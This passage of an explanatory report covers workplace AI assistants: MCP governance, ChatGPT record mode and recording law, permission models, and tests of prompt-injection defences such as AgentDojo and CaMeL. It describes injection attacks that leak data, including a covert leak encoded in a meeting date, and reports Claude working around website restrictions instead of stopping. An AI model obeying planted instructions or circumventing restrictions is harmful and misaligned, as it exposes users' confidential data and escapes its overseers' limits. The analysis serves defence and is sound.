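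The directory's rules address many of the problems that Iqbal and colleagues found in ChatGPT's plugin store. Developers must describe each tool accurately, and they may not hide instructions or interfere with other companies' tools. Anthropic says it reviews software before and after listing it. But a developer can change a listed server's tools without resubmitting them, and Anthropic's *Connector verification* tells users to watch for unexpected changes. Marta never sees the tools' descriptions, so she would be unlikely to notice a change in one.

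Anthropic handles updates to Claude's plugins, which are packages of files, more strictly. Each new version goes through the same validation and security scan as the first. If a version fails, the directory keeps offering the old one, according to Anthropic's developer guide. Anthropic cannot do quite the same for a remote server, because the developer controls the code. However, it could save the approved tool descriptions and suspend any tool whose description changed until someone reviewed the change. That would delay some honest corrections and still miss changes inside the server, but it would have stopped the first version of the Northway attack.

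### The current specification and who runs it

The current specification, dated 28 July 2026, is the fifth release. Its main technical change is that every request now contains all the information the server needs to process it. Previously, a client using a remote server had to open a session and send all its requests to the same machine. Now any of the server's machines can answer, which makes a busy service easier to run.

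Requests to remote servers must also name the tool in a header, a short label outside the main message. A company that runs its own MCP server can therefore block a particular tool at the edge of its network without inspecting the whole message. Servers reject a request if the header and the message disagree, so a caller cannot reach a blocked tool by naming a permitted one in the header (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

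The release also tightened sign-in security. A host like Claude may use dozens of sign-in services, and an attacker who runs one of them could try to get an approval that a user gave through another. Before using a reply, clients now have to check which service sent it.

In December 2025, Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation. Volunteers and company employees develop proposals in working groups, and a group of core maintainers reviews them. Anthropic still has some influence because David Soria Parra, who created MCP there with Justin Spahr-Summers, is one of the release managers. Rules introduced with the July release require maintainers to wait at least 12 months after deprecating a feature before removing it, so companies have time to adapt.

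The maintainers have postponed the next version from December 2026 to 30 March 2027. One priority in their roadmap, updated on 16 November, is sign-in for agents that work when nobody is present (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The current process relies on a person to approve access in a browser, which does not suit an agent that collects Marta's orders at five in the morning. Many servers use pasted API keys or long-lasting tokens for such jobs. The maintainers want agents to have their own identities and to pass only part of their access to any other agents they start. They also plan to finish a method for tying a token to its rightful holder, so that a thief who copied it could not use it elsewhere.

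## ChatGPT record mode and automatic meeting notes

OpenAI released record mode alongside new connectors on 4 June 2025. Connectors let a chatbot search what people have already written, while record mode turns speech into text that ChatGPT can search later. Some of the speakers may work for other companies, have no ChatGPT account and not know that they are being recorded.

### From a conversation to a searchable transcript

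The first version of record mode ran only on Apple computers and could record for up to 120 minutes. It produced a transcript and notes with the key points, action items and open questions. Users could then ask ChatGPT to turn the notes into a project plan, an email or the outline of a program. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Gives ChatGPT More Business Features* reported that the notes included time-stamped citations, which help readers find the passage behind a point.

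When a user records a video call in ChatGPT's record mode, the microphone picks up the user's voice and the app captures the other voices from the computer's sound. ChatGPT transcribes the call as people talk. The user can pause or delete the recording. If the user selects Send when the call ends, ChatGPT uploads the transcript and writes notes, which usually open in canvas for editing.

OpenAI deletes the audio immediately after transcription and does not train its models on it. The transcript and notes follow the same retention settings as the workspace's other chats. If Marta deletes the conversation that contains them, OpenAI removes them from its systems within 30 days, unless the law requires it to keep them.

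When a setting called "Reference record history" is on, ChatGPT can also use past transcripts and notes in later chats. Marta could ask on Friday what the showroom decided on Monday, and ChatGPT would look in hers for the answer. Workspace owners can turn this setting off for everyone. ChatGPT may keep using a recording for a few days after someone deletes its conversation.

### Longer recordings and automatic starts

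Record mode is still limited to Apple computers, but a session can now last four hours. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Record*, the feature is available on the Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise and Edu plans, and is off by default for Enterprise and Edu. The transcript separates the speakers. If ChatGPT cannot identify someone by name, it uses a label such as "Speaker 1", which the user can change.

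Record can also join some meetings from a user's calendar. *ChatGPT Meeting Notes*, a guide from the competing notetaker company MeetGeek, says this requires a Google Calendar connection and works only for Google Meet. Users have to start Record manually for Zoom, Microsoft Teams and Webex.

OpenAI's help page does not explain what other participants see when Record joins a call automatically, so an administrator should test it on an internal call before employees use it with customers. When a user starts a recording manually, the app reminds them to ask the other participants first. They could easily miss that reminder if recording starts automatically while they are still getting ready for the call.

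OpenAI has added ChatGPT Meetings, a place for recordings that can also hold older meetings a company imports. OpenAI's *Enterprise compliance information for ChatGPT record mode* warns that the export service for recordings does not include these imported meetings. If a firm imported two years of sales calls and later had to find everything said to one customer, a search of that export would miss those calls.

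OpenAI excludes transcripts from Business, Enterprise and Edu accounts from model training by default. On a personal Plus or Pro account, it may train on transcripts and notes if the user has left "Improve the model for everyone" on. If an employee records a customer on a personal account, OpenAI could therefore train on a transcript that it would have excluded by default had the employee used the company's account.

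### A visible bot or software on one laptop

Many meeting tools send a bot into the call, where it appears in the list of participants. Otter Notetaker, made by Otter.ai, does this on Google Meet, Zoom and Microsoft Teams. Record mode "simply listens through the device", as 9to5Mac put it at launch, so it doesn't need a bot. Granola, another AI notetaker, does the same.

A bot gives people some warning, but they may not understand what it does with their words. *Brewer v. Otter.ai* (2025), the complaint that began the main lawsuit against Otter, alleges that the bot asks only the meeting's host for permission, and only if the host has no Otter account. If the host has linked an Otter account to the meeting service, the bot may join without asking anyone. Other participants cannot turn it off, whereas Read.ai, a competitor, lets anyone in the meeting stop the recording.

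Otter can also join meetings that nobody meant to record. Barnes & Thornburg's *AI Note-Taking Tools, Silent Recording, and the Consent Problem* (2026), a law firm alert, says that once an employee gives Otter access to a calendar, it can join every meeting listed, including those the employee declined. It can then email notes to the other attendees and prompt them to connect their own accounts. Otter keeps the data it has already captured even if an administrator revokes its access.

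When an app records a meeting through a user's device, the other participants depend on that user to tell them. Granola can post a message in the meeting chat or put a watermark on the user's video, but both are off by default. Granola has advertised the lack of notice as an advantage, telling customers that "Other people in the room won't know it's there."

The table shows how each product usually works. The Otter column is based on the 2025 complaint, and the last column covers recordings that a user starts manually.

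| | Otter Notetaker | Granola | ChatGPT record mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it captures speech | A bot joins the call | Microphone and computer sound | Microphone and computer sound |
| What others see by default | A bot in the participant list | Nothing | Nothing |
| Optional notice | Email before the meeting | Chat message or video watermark | The user has to tell people |
| Audio | Otter keeps recordings | Granola says it does not save audio | OpenAI deletes it after transcription |
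| Training on meeting data | Yes, on de-identified audio and on transcripts | Yes, on anonymised data, on free and business plans unless the user opts out | Not for business accounts by default; possible for personal accounts |

In June 2026, PYMNTS's *The Meeting Bot Nobody Invited Is Now Exhibit A* cited a New York Times report that corporate lawyers had begun removing AI notetakers before meetings started. A host can remove a bot but cannot remove, or even see, notetaking software on someone else's laptop, so a company that bans visible bots may push people towards tools that are harder to notice.

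### One call between three states

American law on recording varies by state, and a single video call can involve several states. Suppose Marta, in New York, calls Ben in California and Rosa in Illinois to discuss prices that all three want to keep private. She starts record mode without telling them.

The federal Wiretap Act generally allows this, because it requires the consent of only one party to the conversation, and Marta has consented. New York also has a one-party rule. California's Invasion of Privacy Act, however, requires everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation, meaning one that a participant reasonably expects nobody to overhear or record. A private talk about prices is probably confidential.

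Another state's recording law may apply to Marta's call even though she is in New York. In 2006 the California Supreme Court applied California's rule to calls with clients in California that a brokerage had recorded at its office in Georgia, where the law required only one party's consent. The simplest course is to follow the strictest law that covers anyone on the call.

| Law | Whose consent it requires | Marta's unannounced recording |
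|---|---|---|
| Federal Wiretap Act | One party's | Lawful, unless the exception for crimes and torts applies |
| New York's recording law | One party's | Lawful |
| California's Invasion of Privacy Act | Everyone's, for a confidential conversation | Probably unlawful |
| Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act | Written consent from each person whose voiceprint a company collects | Depends on whether the software makes voiceprints |

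Under the exception in the first row, one-party consent does not protect someone who intercepts a conversation in order to commit a crime or a tort (a wrong for which the victim can sue). If Marta recorded Ben to blackmail him, her consent would not protect her. It is less clear whether the exception covers a company that wants the recording to train its models. Morrison Foerster's *A MoFo Privacy Minute Q&A* explains that the people suing Otter call such training a separate tort because the company takes their words for its own profit.

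Barnes & Thornburg doubted that this argument would work against Granola. The federal appeals court that covers California requires a wrongful purpose beyond the interception itself, and the torts alleged against Granola consist largely of the recording itself.

The Illinois law concerns voiceprints, which are measurements that can identify a person by voice. Software can separate "Speaker 1" from "Speaker 2" within one call without being able to recognise either in later calls, so speaker labels don't prove that a product makes voiceprints. OpenAI does not explain on its help page how ChatGPT attaches names to speakers. A firm with staff or customers in Illinois should ask OpenAI how this works before turning the feature on.

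O'Connell writes in *Your AI Notetaker Just Became A Liability* that a person can claim $5,000 in damages per violation under California's law. If Marta secretly recorded ten weekly calls with Ben and a court counted each as a violation, Ben could claim $50,000. The federal law allows the greater of $10,000 or $100 a day.

Marta can avoid most of this by asking before she starts, but "I'm recording this" may not be enough. *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) describes a lawsuit by a woman who phoned a Chipotle restaurant and heard that her call would be recorded. She alleges that the notice didn't tell her an outside company, SoundHound AI, would receive the conversation and use it to improve its models. Marta should say that ChatGPT will transcribe the call and that her firm will keep the transcript, and should let Ben and Rosa refuse.

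### Recording colleagues in Europe

OpenAI's help page lists no country where record mode is unavailable, and it makes users responsible for following the law wherever they and the other speakers are. For a company in the European Union, that law includes the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

A recording of an identifiable person is personal data under the GDPR, and so is a transcript with their name in it. The employer needs a lawful basis for processing either one. European regulators consider consent a poor basis at work, because an employee may be afraid to refuse a manager. An employer is more likely to rely on its "legitimate interests". It then has to show that the recording serves a real purpose, that it is necessary for that purpose, and that the employees' interests do not outweigh the benefit.

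A transcript of a complicated contract negotiation might pass this test. A rule that teams must record every meeting would be much harder to justify, since most teams have managed with a few written notes.

Employers must also tell people that they are being recorded and why. Employees can ask for a copy of their data and, where the employer relies on legitimate interests, object to its use. These rights matter more when a chatbot can search the transcripts. A manager could ask ChatGPT how often an employee admitted to missing a deadline last year, which would turn notes made for another purpose into a way of monitoring staff.

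National laws can go further. In Germany, a works council, which represents employees, has a say before an employer introduces technology that can monitor their behaviour or performance. A company that just turned on record mode and told staff to be careful could therefore break this rule before anyone recorded a customer. Secretly recording a private conversation can also be a crime in Germany.

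### The lawsuit against Otter

Justin Brewer, who had no Otter account, joined a Zoom meeting on 24 February 2025 in which another participant was using Otter Notetaker. On 15 August 2025 he sued Otter in a federal court in California, alleging that it had recorded him without consent and used his words to train its speech recognition. Otter had more than 25 million users at the time, so a ruling could affect many meetings.

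Other people filed similar suits within weeks. That August, Bloomberg Law's *Otter.ai Handed BIPA Class Suit Over Voice Print Collection* (2025) reported one in which two Illinois plaintiffs alleged that Otter collected voiceprints without the written consent and disclosures that Illinois requires. The court combined the cases in October as *In re Otter.AI Privacy Litigation*.

Much of the dispute is about Otter's role in the conversation. Otter argued that it is not an outside eavesdropper because it provides a service at the direction of the host or account holder, much like a tape recorder used by whoever presses the button. It also argued that the plaintiffs had not suffered an injury concrete enough for a federal court to hear the case.

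The plaintiffs replied that a tape recorder does not send conversations to its manufacturer for the company's own use. ZwillGen's *The First Major AI Meeting Assistant Lawsuit* (2026) describes their allegations that Otter received the audio on its own servers, trained its models on it and built voice profiles that could recognise people across meetings. In its privacy policy, Otter told account holders to get permission from colleagues and others. The plaintiffs objected that this shifted Otter's duty to get permission onto its customers, and that few participants would read the policy.

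Judge Eumi Lee ruled on 13 August 2026. According to Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026), the court found it plausible that Otter had kept and used conversations for its own commercial purposes, so the plaintiffs could argue that it was a third-party eavesdropper. O'Connell adds that Lee also found the tortious-purpose argument plausible, one day after Barnes & Thornburg published its doubts about that argument in the Granola case.

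| Claim | Result in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Federal Wiretap Act | Continues |
| California Invasion of Privacy Act, core wiretapping claim | Continues |
| Illinois biometric law | Continues |
| Federal and state laws on unauthorised computer access | Dismissed, because the plaintiffs had not shown a loss that those laws recognise |
| Invasion of privacy | Continues only for a plaintiff who described a call with a medical provider |

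MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026) reported that the plaintiffs may amend the claims that Lee dismissed. Plaintiffs who only called their conversations "sensitive" had not given the court enough detail to support an invasion-of-privacy claim.

The ruling decides only whether the claims may continue. At this stage a judge generally assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and asks whether they would support a claim. Otter can still dispute how its software works, what people agreed to and what it did with their data. O'Connell, a consultant to wealth-management firms, overstates the ruling by writing that the court "held" that a notetaker vendor can be a liable eavesdropper and that these laws also apply to the vendor's customers. Otter's customers are not defendants. A firm that secretly records a client could still be sued, but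 this ruling did not settle whether it would lose.

Other courts have dismissed similar cases early. In January 2026 a federal court in Illinois dismissed a claim over AI transcription of calls to dental clinics, according to Holland & Knight (2026). The plaintiff had relied only on the federal Wiretap Act, not on a state law such as California's. In July, a California federal court dismissed a complaint about Google's Gemini in Gmail, Chat and Meet because the plaintiffs had not identified any personal information that Gemini accessed. The plaintiffs could also turn the features off, the court noted, whereas Brewer could not turn off another person's notetaker.

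Unlike Otter, OpenAI does not by default train on record mode transcripts from business accounts. This could matter in court because it weakens the argument that OpenAI is listening for its own purposes. But courts disagree about whether that argument requires a vendor to actually use the data for itself or only to be able to. A contract that forbids such use would help the defense under either approach. A personal account with training turned on would look more like the product that Brewer described.

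### The lawsuit against Granola

On 30 July 2026, two weeks before the Otter ruling, a plaintiff filed *Chamberlain v. Granola* in the same federal district. Granola uses no bot, and the plaintiff argues that people cannot consent to a notetaker they don't know is there. The suit makes claims under the federal Wiretap Act and California's privacy law, among others. Granola seems to have a weaker position on notice than Otter, which could at least point to a bot in the participant list.

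Granola tells customers they are responsible for deciding what notice or consent the law requires, much as Otter and OpenAI do. It says it does not save audio, but that may not be a defence, because one part of California's law covers intercepting a conversation as it happens. Granola acknowledges that it cannot extract data from a model after training. If Ben discovered in September that Granola had trained a model on his July call, he could ask it to delete the transcript but could not have his words removed from the model.

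The plaintiff may still struggle to represent people across the United States. The plaintiff lives in Florida, and only claims under California law would remain if the federal claim fails.

### When the notes are wrong

OpenAI warns that ChatGPT may make transcription mistakes and that record mode works best in English. It recommends a headset and a quiet room, but its help page gives no error rate for the transcripts or the notes.

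Engineers usually measure transcription with the word error rate. They compare the transcript with what people actually said, count the words that the software replaced, omitted or added, and divide by the number of words spoken:

word error rate = (replaced + omitted + added) ÷ words spoken

People speak at very roughly 150 words a minute, so an hour's meeting contains about 9,000 words. An illustrative error rate of 2% would mean 180 errors. Most would probably be harmless, such as a missing "the". But suppose Ben says, "We can't take the tables before 17 March," and the transcript has "can" instead of "can't". That one error, in about 0.01% of the words, reverses the delivery terms.

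The notes can be wrong even if the transcript is right. ChatGPT might record a suggestion as a decision, or attribute one speaker's promise to another. Word error rate doesn't measure these mistakes. Counting wrong or missing decisions, names, dates and amounts would be more useful, and a company could do this by comparing the notes with minutes taken by hand at a few test meetings.

A mistake in the notes can also spread. If they wrongly record that Ben will accept early delivery, Marta may ask ChatGPT to turn them into a delivery plan, and a later chat may use them to answer a colleague's question. The time-stamped citation leads back to the transcript, which contains the same error, and by then OpenAI has deleted the audio, so nobody can listen again. The deletion protects everyone's privacy, but Marta should therefore check the important points while people still remember them, preferably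 by sending the notes to Ben and Rosa the same day.

In an American lawsuit, each side can usually demand relevant documents from the other, which can include transcripts and AI-written notes. A judge could therefore see an offhand remark that nobody would have put in the minutes. If the meeting was with a lawyer, the other side may also argue that sharing the conversation with an outside notetaker ended its confidentiality. A company that expects a lawsuit generally has to preserve relevant records, including awkward transcripts.

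An accurate transcript could equally help Marta prove what Ben agreed to. Ben could object that software wrote it and that no recording survives. Meeting notes that Ben had approved by email the same afternoon would be much better evidence.

A 2025 lawsuit against Sharp HealthCare, a hospital group in San Diego, alleges that AI-written medical notes falsely stated that patients had consented to being recorded. A clinic that relied on such a note as evidence of consent would first have to prove that the patient had actually consented.

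## Permissions, approvals, logs and rules compared

The table shows the products as they stood in late 2026, except for the original ChatGPT plugins, which closed in 2024.

| Product | Whose permissions apply | Default | Write actions | Approval | Ways data can leave | Logs for the employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT plugins | The user's, if the plugin had a sign-in | Off until the user enabled a plugin | If the plugin offered them | Mostly left to the plugin's developer | Requests to plugins and web addresses | None through the Compliance API, which came later |
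| Code Interpreter in ordinary chats | Covers files the user uploads | On, without internet access | Creates new files | None | Files the user downloads | Chat records on Enterprise and Edu |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | The user's | Can search whatever the user can open | Mostly drafts | The user accepts or sends the draft | Sent drafts; links and images, which Microsoft filters | Audit records in Microsoft Purview |
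| ChatGPT apps | The user's, or a team account's | On for Business; a selected set for new Enterprise workspaces | If the administrator allows them | From "Always ask" to "Allow all actions" | Messages, shared files, web searches and links | App activity on Enterprise and Edu |
| ChatGPT workspace agents | The user's or a shared account's; always shared in Slack | On for Business, off for Enterprise at launch | If the administrator and builder allow them | Asks by default; the builder may choose "Never ask" | Slack replies and connected apps | Runs, app calls and memory changes on Enterprise and Edu |
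| Claude's connectors | Normally the user's | Off until an owner adds one | If the owner allows the tool | Set for each tool, but research mode does not ask again | Connected services and web requests | Audit logs on Enterprise |
| ChatGPT record mode | No file permissions apply to the speech | Off for Enterprise and Edu | Creates a transcript and notes | The user starts it, or sets it to join meetings | Shared notes and later chats | Recordings, but not imported meetings |

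Most products that search company data start from the user's existing permissions. The exceptions, such as an agent in Slack or a recurring team task, serve groups in which several people use one account.

OpenAI's defaults are more open for Business customers than for Enterprise customers. The logs also depend on the plan, because OpenAI offers its Compliance Platform only to eligible Enterprise and Edu customers. A ten-person firm on Business gets the more open defaults and fewer records for investigating a mistake. Small firms may want a product that works without much setup, but they are less likely to employ someone to review the settings.

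Settings can also be inconsistent within one product. In OpenAI's current controls, an empty list of allowed email domains lets accounts from every domain connect to an app, but an empty list of allowed drives in Google Drive blocks every shared drive. In Microsoft Teams, clearing the lists removes their restrictions. An administrator used to the Google Drive setting could clear the Teams lists to block access and accidentally allow it instead. OpenAI recommends testing one permitted item and one restricted item after each change, which should reveal the mistake.

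### How well delegated permission protects a company

Delegated permission keeps Priya, the trainee, out of the Negotiations folder when she uses her own account. It also limits theft, because an attacker who takes control of Marta's chatbot can reach only what Marta can. Ordinary software enforces the limit, so it holds even when the model follows a hostile instruction.

But delegated permission did not stop the attacks themselves. In EchoLeak, ShadowLeak and the GitHub demonstration, the user was entitled to see the data, so every check passed, and no check covered where the data went next. Delegated permission also gives no protection when the underlying permissions are wrong, as with the forgotten salary file, or when a server's code mixes up its customers, as Asana's did.

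The limit can also be much broader than a task requires. To total last quarter's sales, Marta's chatbot needs one spreadsheet, but delegated permission may let it search her whole mailbox and drive. Some products allow a tighter limit. OpenAI, for example, has an option to restrict a workspace agent to one Google document. If an attacker took over that agent, the agent could still read only that document through the Google app, regardless of who was using the agent. The builder has to know in advance which document the job needs, so this restriction suits a weekly report better than open-ended questions.

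### A rule that counts everyone who will see the answer

Bhatt and colleagues proposed participant-aware access control in 2025 because systems that use delegated permission check only what the person asking may read. Under their rule, a chatbot may use a document in an answer only if everyone who will see the answer is allowed to read the document.

The rule is short in set notation. Let A(d) be the set of people who may read document d, and let R be the set of people who will see the answer, including the person who asked. The chatbot may use d only if

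R ⊆ A(d)

which means that every member of R is also a member of A(d). Suppose Marta, Priya and Daniel, the outside accountant, have access to these documents:

| Document | Marta | Priya | Daniel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product catalogue | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Price list | Yes | Yes | No |
| Draft accounts | Yes | No | Yes |
| Negotiations file | Yes | No | No |

When Marta asks a question in a private chat, R = {Marta} and the chatbot can use all four documents. When she asks in a channel that she shares with Priya, R = {Marta, Priya} and it can use only the catalogue and the price list. For an email to Daniel, R = {Marta, Daniel} and it can use the catalogue and the draft accounts. If Marta copies Priya into that email, it can use only the catalogue.

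Each added reader can only reduce the set of documents that everyone can open, so a chatbot limited to that set may give large groups poor answers. Suppose each of five readers can open 80% of a company's documents, and one person's access is unrelated to another's. All five can then open 0.8⁵, or about 33%, of the documents. Colleagues in one department usually have similar access, so they would lose less. Customers would lose more, since most cannot open anything on the company's drive.

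An exception makes the proposal more practical. When the chatbot drafts a reply for Marta to review, she can explicitly agree to use a document that Daniel is not allowed to read. The chatbot must leave the document out of any message it sends without review.

The paper claims that its design "provably protects confidentiality", but this depends on knowing everyone who will receive the data. In EchoLeak, the employee asked Copilot a question alone, so R would seem to contain only that employee, and every document would pass. The data then went to the attacker's server in a request for an image. To prevent this, the software would have to count the server, or the sender of every email it used, as a reader. The rule also relies on accurate access lists, as the paper acknowledges. The salary file from 2019 is open to the whole company, so Copilot could still show it to the trainee.

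Microsoft already applies a related rule in Copilot Tuning, which trains a model further on a company's own documents. A person can use the model only if they are allowed to read every document in its training data. A model for the whole company can therefore be trained only on documents that everyone is allowed to read, and only a few lawyers might be able to use one trained on the legal department's contracts. Finding the combination that covers the most people and documents is computationally hard, so Microsoft's method starts with the groups in existing access lists and looks for others who can read the same files.

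### What a person can check before approving

Human approval works best when the approval prompt shows what is wrong. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes a card that shows the app and the proposed action, which the user can allow or decline. If the card shows an email going to an address Marta has never seen, she has a good chance of stopping it. The guide does not mention showing which text led the model to propose the action, so an action prompted by a stranger's email may look the same as one Marta requested.

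A careful reader can miss some leaks. Bhatt and colleagues describe an attack in which a hostile email makes the assistant look up a confidential figure and encode it in a harmless-looking reply. For example, a competitor could ask Marta for a meeting and receive the answer "How about 27 March?", where the day reveals the Leeds showroom's 27% discount. Marta could read the whole reply, find nothing wrong and send it. She would have a much better reason to stop if a prompt warned her that the reply used the Negotiations file, which the recipient may not open.

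People also get used to prompts, and few testers in Anthropic's study of a programming tool refused a clearly dangerous command. Research on web browsers suggests that the design of a warning matters. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) examined more than 25 million warnings and found that users ignored about 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections, but only about a third of Firefox's. Browser warnings interrupt people less often than a busy agent might, and the two browsers had different users, so the figures do not predict how many people would approve a bad email. But they suggest that a company should test its approval prompts rather than assume they work.

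OpenAI does not offer members of managed workspaces a lasting "Always allow" option for these app prompts. This stops one hurried click from authorising every later action, but members see more prompts. A company can reduce them by allowing low-risk actions automatically, though predicting which actions qualify can be difficult.

Scheduled work makes human approval harder. According to OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, one person's event-triggered tasks can run up to 30 times an hour and 720 times a day in total. If every run needed approval, Marta would get a prompt every two minutes at the hourly limit. A task that needs approval at 5 a.m. pauses until she reviews it, so her report may not be ready when she arrives.

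The builder of a workspace agent can avoid the wait for approval by choosing "Never ask", but is then approving emails before the model has written them or received the messages they are based on. It is safer to let the agent save drafts overnight, or to limit it to known recipients. According to OpenAI, administrators can also limit the inputs to app actions across the whole workspace, so they do not have to rely on every builder to add the same rule.

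### How defences performed in tests

Many tests of these defences use AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with prompt injections hidden in the data. In *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents*, Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues (2025) used its banking tasks. Their fictional agent had 11 tools and handled 16 tasks for a bank customer. The data contained hostile instructions to email some of the customer's details to an attacker.

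The researchers tried four versions of the attack on six models. On average, about 20% of attempts succeeded, but 40% did against Llama 4. Most models refused to send a password when the attack asked for nothing else, but many sent an account balance or address. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the best models at the ordinary tasks, leaked data in 93% of cases when the attack did not ask for a password. Its refusals seem to have depended on recognising an obviously sensitive item, which would not help a company whose secrets are prices and customer names.

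The researchers then tested four defences with GPT-4o. They also wrote 32 more banking tasks, for a total of 48 (their conclusion gives the total as 45). Without a defence, about 15% of attacks on the larger set succeeded.

| Defence | How it works | Attacks that succeeded, 16 tasks | Result on the larger set |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Injection detector | Another model checks tool results and stops the task if it finds an attack | 0% | Near zero, but with a large loss of usefulness |
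| Repeating the request | The software restates the user's request after each tool call | 0% | No longer near zero |
| Tool filtering | The model limits itself to the tools that the task needs | 3.1% | Near zero |
| Data markers | The software marks tool results and tells the model to ignore instructions in them | Above 3.1% | Better than no defence |

The smaller test shows why a company should be wary of a claimed 0% attack success rate. It had 64 cases, from sixteen tasks and four versions of the attack, so zero successes would be compatible with a true rate of nearly 5%. Repeating the user's request appeared to work perfectly on the original tasks but failed on a wider range.

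Alizadeh and colleagues also found that attacks worked better on tasks that retrieved information than on tasks such as making a payment. A request to send someone the customer's details fits more naturally when the agent is already looking them up. This is a concern for workplace chatbots because much of their work is finding and summarising information. But the models date from 2024 and 2025, the bank was invented, and the researchers assumed the attacker knew a good deal about the system. The results are more useful for comparing defences than for estimating the risk in a current product.

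Google DeepMind's CaMeL tries to prevent hostile text from choosing the agent's actions at all. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Suppose Marta asks for the sales totals to be emailed to Daniel:

1. A model that sees only Marta's request writes a short program: find the spreadsheet, extract the totals and email them to Daniel.
2. Other software runs the program. When it needs to extract something from the spreadsheet, it calls a second model, which cannot use any tools.
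3. The software keeps track of where each piece of data came from and who may receive it.
4. Before each tool call, the software checks this record against the company's rules.

A sentence in the distributors' notes cannot add another email to the program, because the model that wrote the program was never given the notes. In AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with this protection, compared with 84% for a system without it. The loss is modest, but Debenedetti also led the team that created AgentDojo. A company using CaMeL would have to write and maintain the rules, and the design is less suited to open-ended requests such as "do whatever Daniel asks in his latest email", where the steps depend on outside text.

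CaMeL does not guarantee that the extracted information is true, so a hostile note could still make the totals wrong. Bhatt and colleagues add that their meeting-date attack would still work. Marta asked for a reply to that email, so the program contains only the expected steps, and the reply leaks the discount in an ordinary-looking date. Their access rule would stop this leak by keeping the discount out of the prompt. The two designs could work well together, with CaMeL controlling the actions and the access rule controlling access to the documents.

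The choice of model also affects security. In *Breaking Agent Backbones*, Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues (2025) compared 34 models using a collection of 194,331 attacks that people had written in an online game. Each test froze an imaginary agent at one step, inserted an attack and scored the model's response. The tests covered ten applications, each with three levels of protection. Models that reasoned before answering were generally more secure, but larger models were not. The tests left out permissions, network limits and most other software around the model, so a less secure model in a well-restricted product could still be the safer purchase.

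Newer models resist single attacks much better, but repeated attempts still improve an attacker's chances, as the results for Claude Opus 4.7 showed. Many filters that did well in their makers' tests have failed against attackers who adapted to them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reported this for most of the 12 defences it examined.

### Harm without an outside attacker

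A model can also cause harm while trying to do what its user asked. Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had encountered a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

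Anthropic had also examined incidents in which Claude took offensive actions while trying to solve the company's cybersecurity exercises. It considered such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to conduct a cyberattack. The October cases are closer to office work, because websites and internal tools are full of restrictions. If Marta's chatbot cannot open a supplier's order page, it should report that instead of looking for another way in. A prompt injection filter would not stop it from looking, since there is no hostile text to find, but limits on which sites and actions the chatbot can use would still apply.

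### Logs and access to employees' chats

OpenAI's Compliance Platform gives Enterprise and Edu customers records that they can send to their own security and legal tools. According to OpenAI, the platform consists of an event log, where new entries are added without changing old ones, and the Compliance API, which lets other software request the current state of items in the workspace.

For workspace agents, the log records when a run starts, finishes or fails, which apps the agent called, and when it read or changed its memory. If an attack like ZombieAgent, which planted instructions in ChatGPT's memory, reached an agent, the memory records would be especially useful to a company investigating it. OpenAI says 99% of events appear in the log within 30 minutes, which is quick enough for an investigation but too slow to stop an email from being sent.

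The log currently keeps events for only 30 days, so a company that wants older records has to download them continuously. The public learned of ShadowLeak about three months after OpenAI did. If a company learned of a similar flaw that late and had saved no records, it could not use the log to check the weeks before OpenAI received the report.

The logs' coverage is also not entirely clear. OpenAI writes on one page that the platform logs all app calls, but on another that coverage varies and administrators should confirm it for each app. The Compliance API includes scheduled tasks but not the links used to share them. An administrator could test the coverage by making a few requests and checking whether each one appears.

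The same records also give employers considerable power over staff. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' policies, recorded a revision of OpenAI's Enterprise Privacy terms on 28 May 2026. The old terms stated that only end users could view their conversations, but under the new ones administrators "can view, access, export, and delete end user conversations in the workspace". The revision also moved control over how long OpenAI keeps conversations from users to administrators. In July, OpenAI changed "control" to "can control". ConductAtlas considered this a meaningful shift, but it may only be a drafting correction.

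OpenAI's *Data access for your managed ChatGPT account* warns employees that an administrator may be able to access, export, audit, keep and delete their prompts, uploaded files and ChatGPT's answers. The administrator may also choose to share that data with OpenAI to improve its models.

Not every administrator can open every chat. In an Enterprise workspace, only an owner can create the credentials needed for sensitive compliance data. OpenAI states that Business administrators do not automatically get access to members' ordinary private conversations. The May revision of the terms seems partly to cover what Enterprise customers could already do, since OpenAI had introduced the Compliance API in 2024. The Ledger's *OpenAI Gives Workspace Admins The Keys To Employee Chats* instead presented the revision as a transfer of control from employees to employers.

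Some newer features could mislead employees about this. Since October 2026, Enterprise workspace members have been able to lock a chat behind a four-digit PIN, which keeps it out of the ordinary history and search. OpenAI says the messages still appear in the compliance logs. If Marta asked about a medical condition and locked the chat, a colleague who borrowed her laptop couldn't read it, but an authorised investigator at her company still could.

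Marta could use a personal account for private questions, as OpenAI recommends for activity outside work. But if employees distrust the company's account, some may also take work questions to a personal one, where the employer has no logs and OpenAI may train on the content. For supported apps, an Enterprise customer can ask OpenAI to block employees from making new connections between their work accounts and outside ChatGPT workspaces. Marta could still paste a contract into her personal account. A company could give employees less reason to use personal accounts for work by requiring two people to approve any search of employees' chats and by telling staff when it has made one.

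European employers also have to respect privacy at work. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights found that Romania had not adequately protected an employee whose employer had read his messages. The company had banned personal use of its computers, but the Romanian courts had not properly considered whether it had told him in advance how far the monitoring would go. A notice from OpenAI that administrators "may" have access to chats would probably not replace a clear explanation from the employer of when and why it reads them.

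### What official bodies ask for

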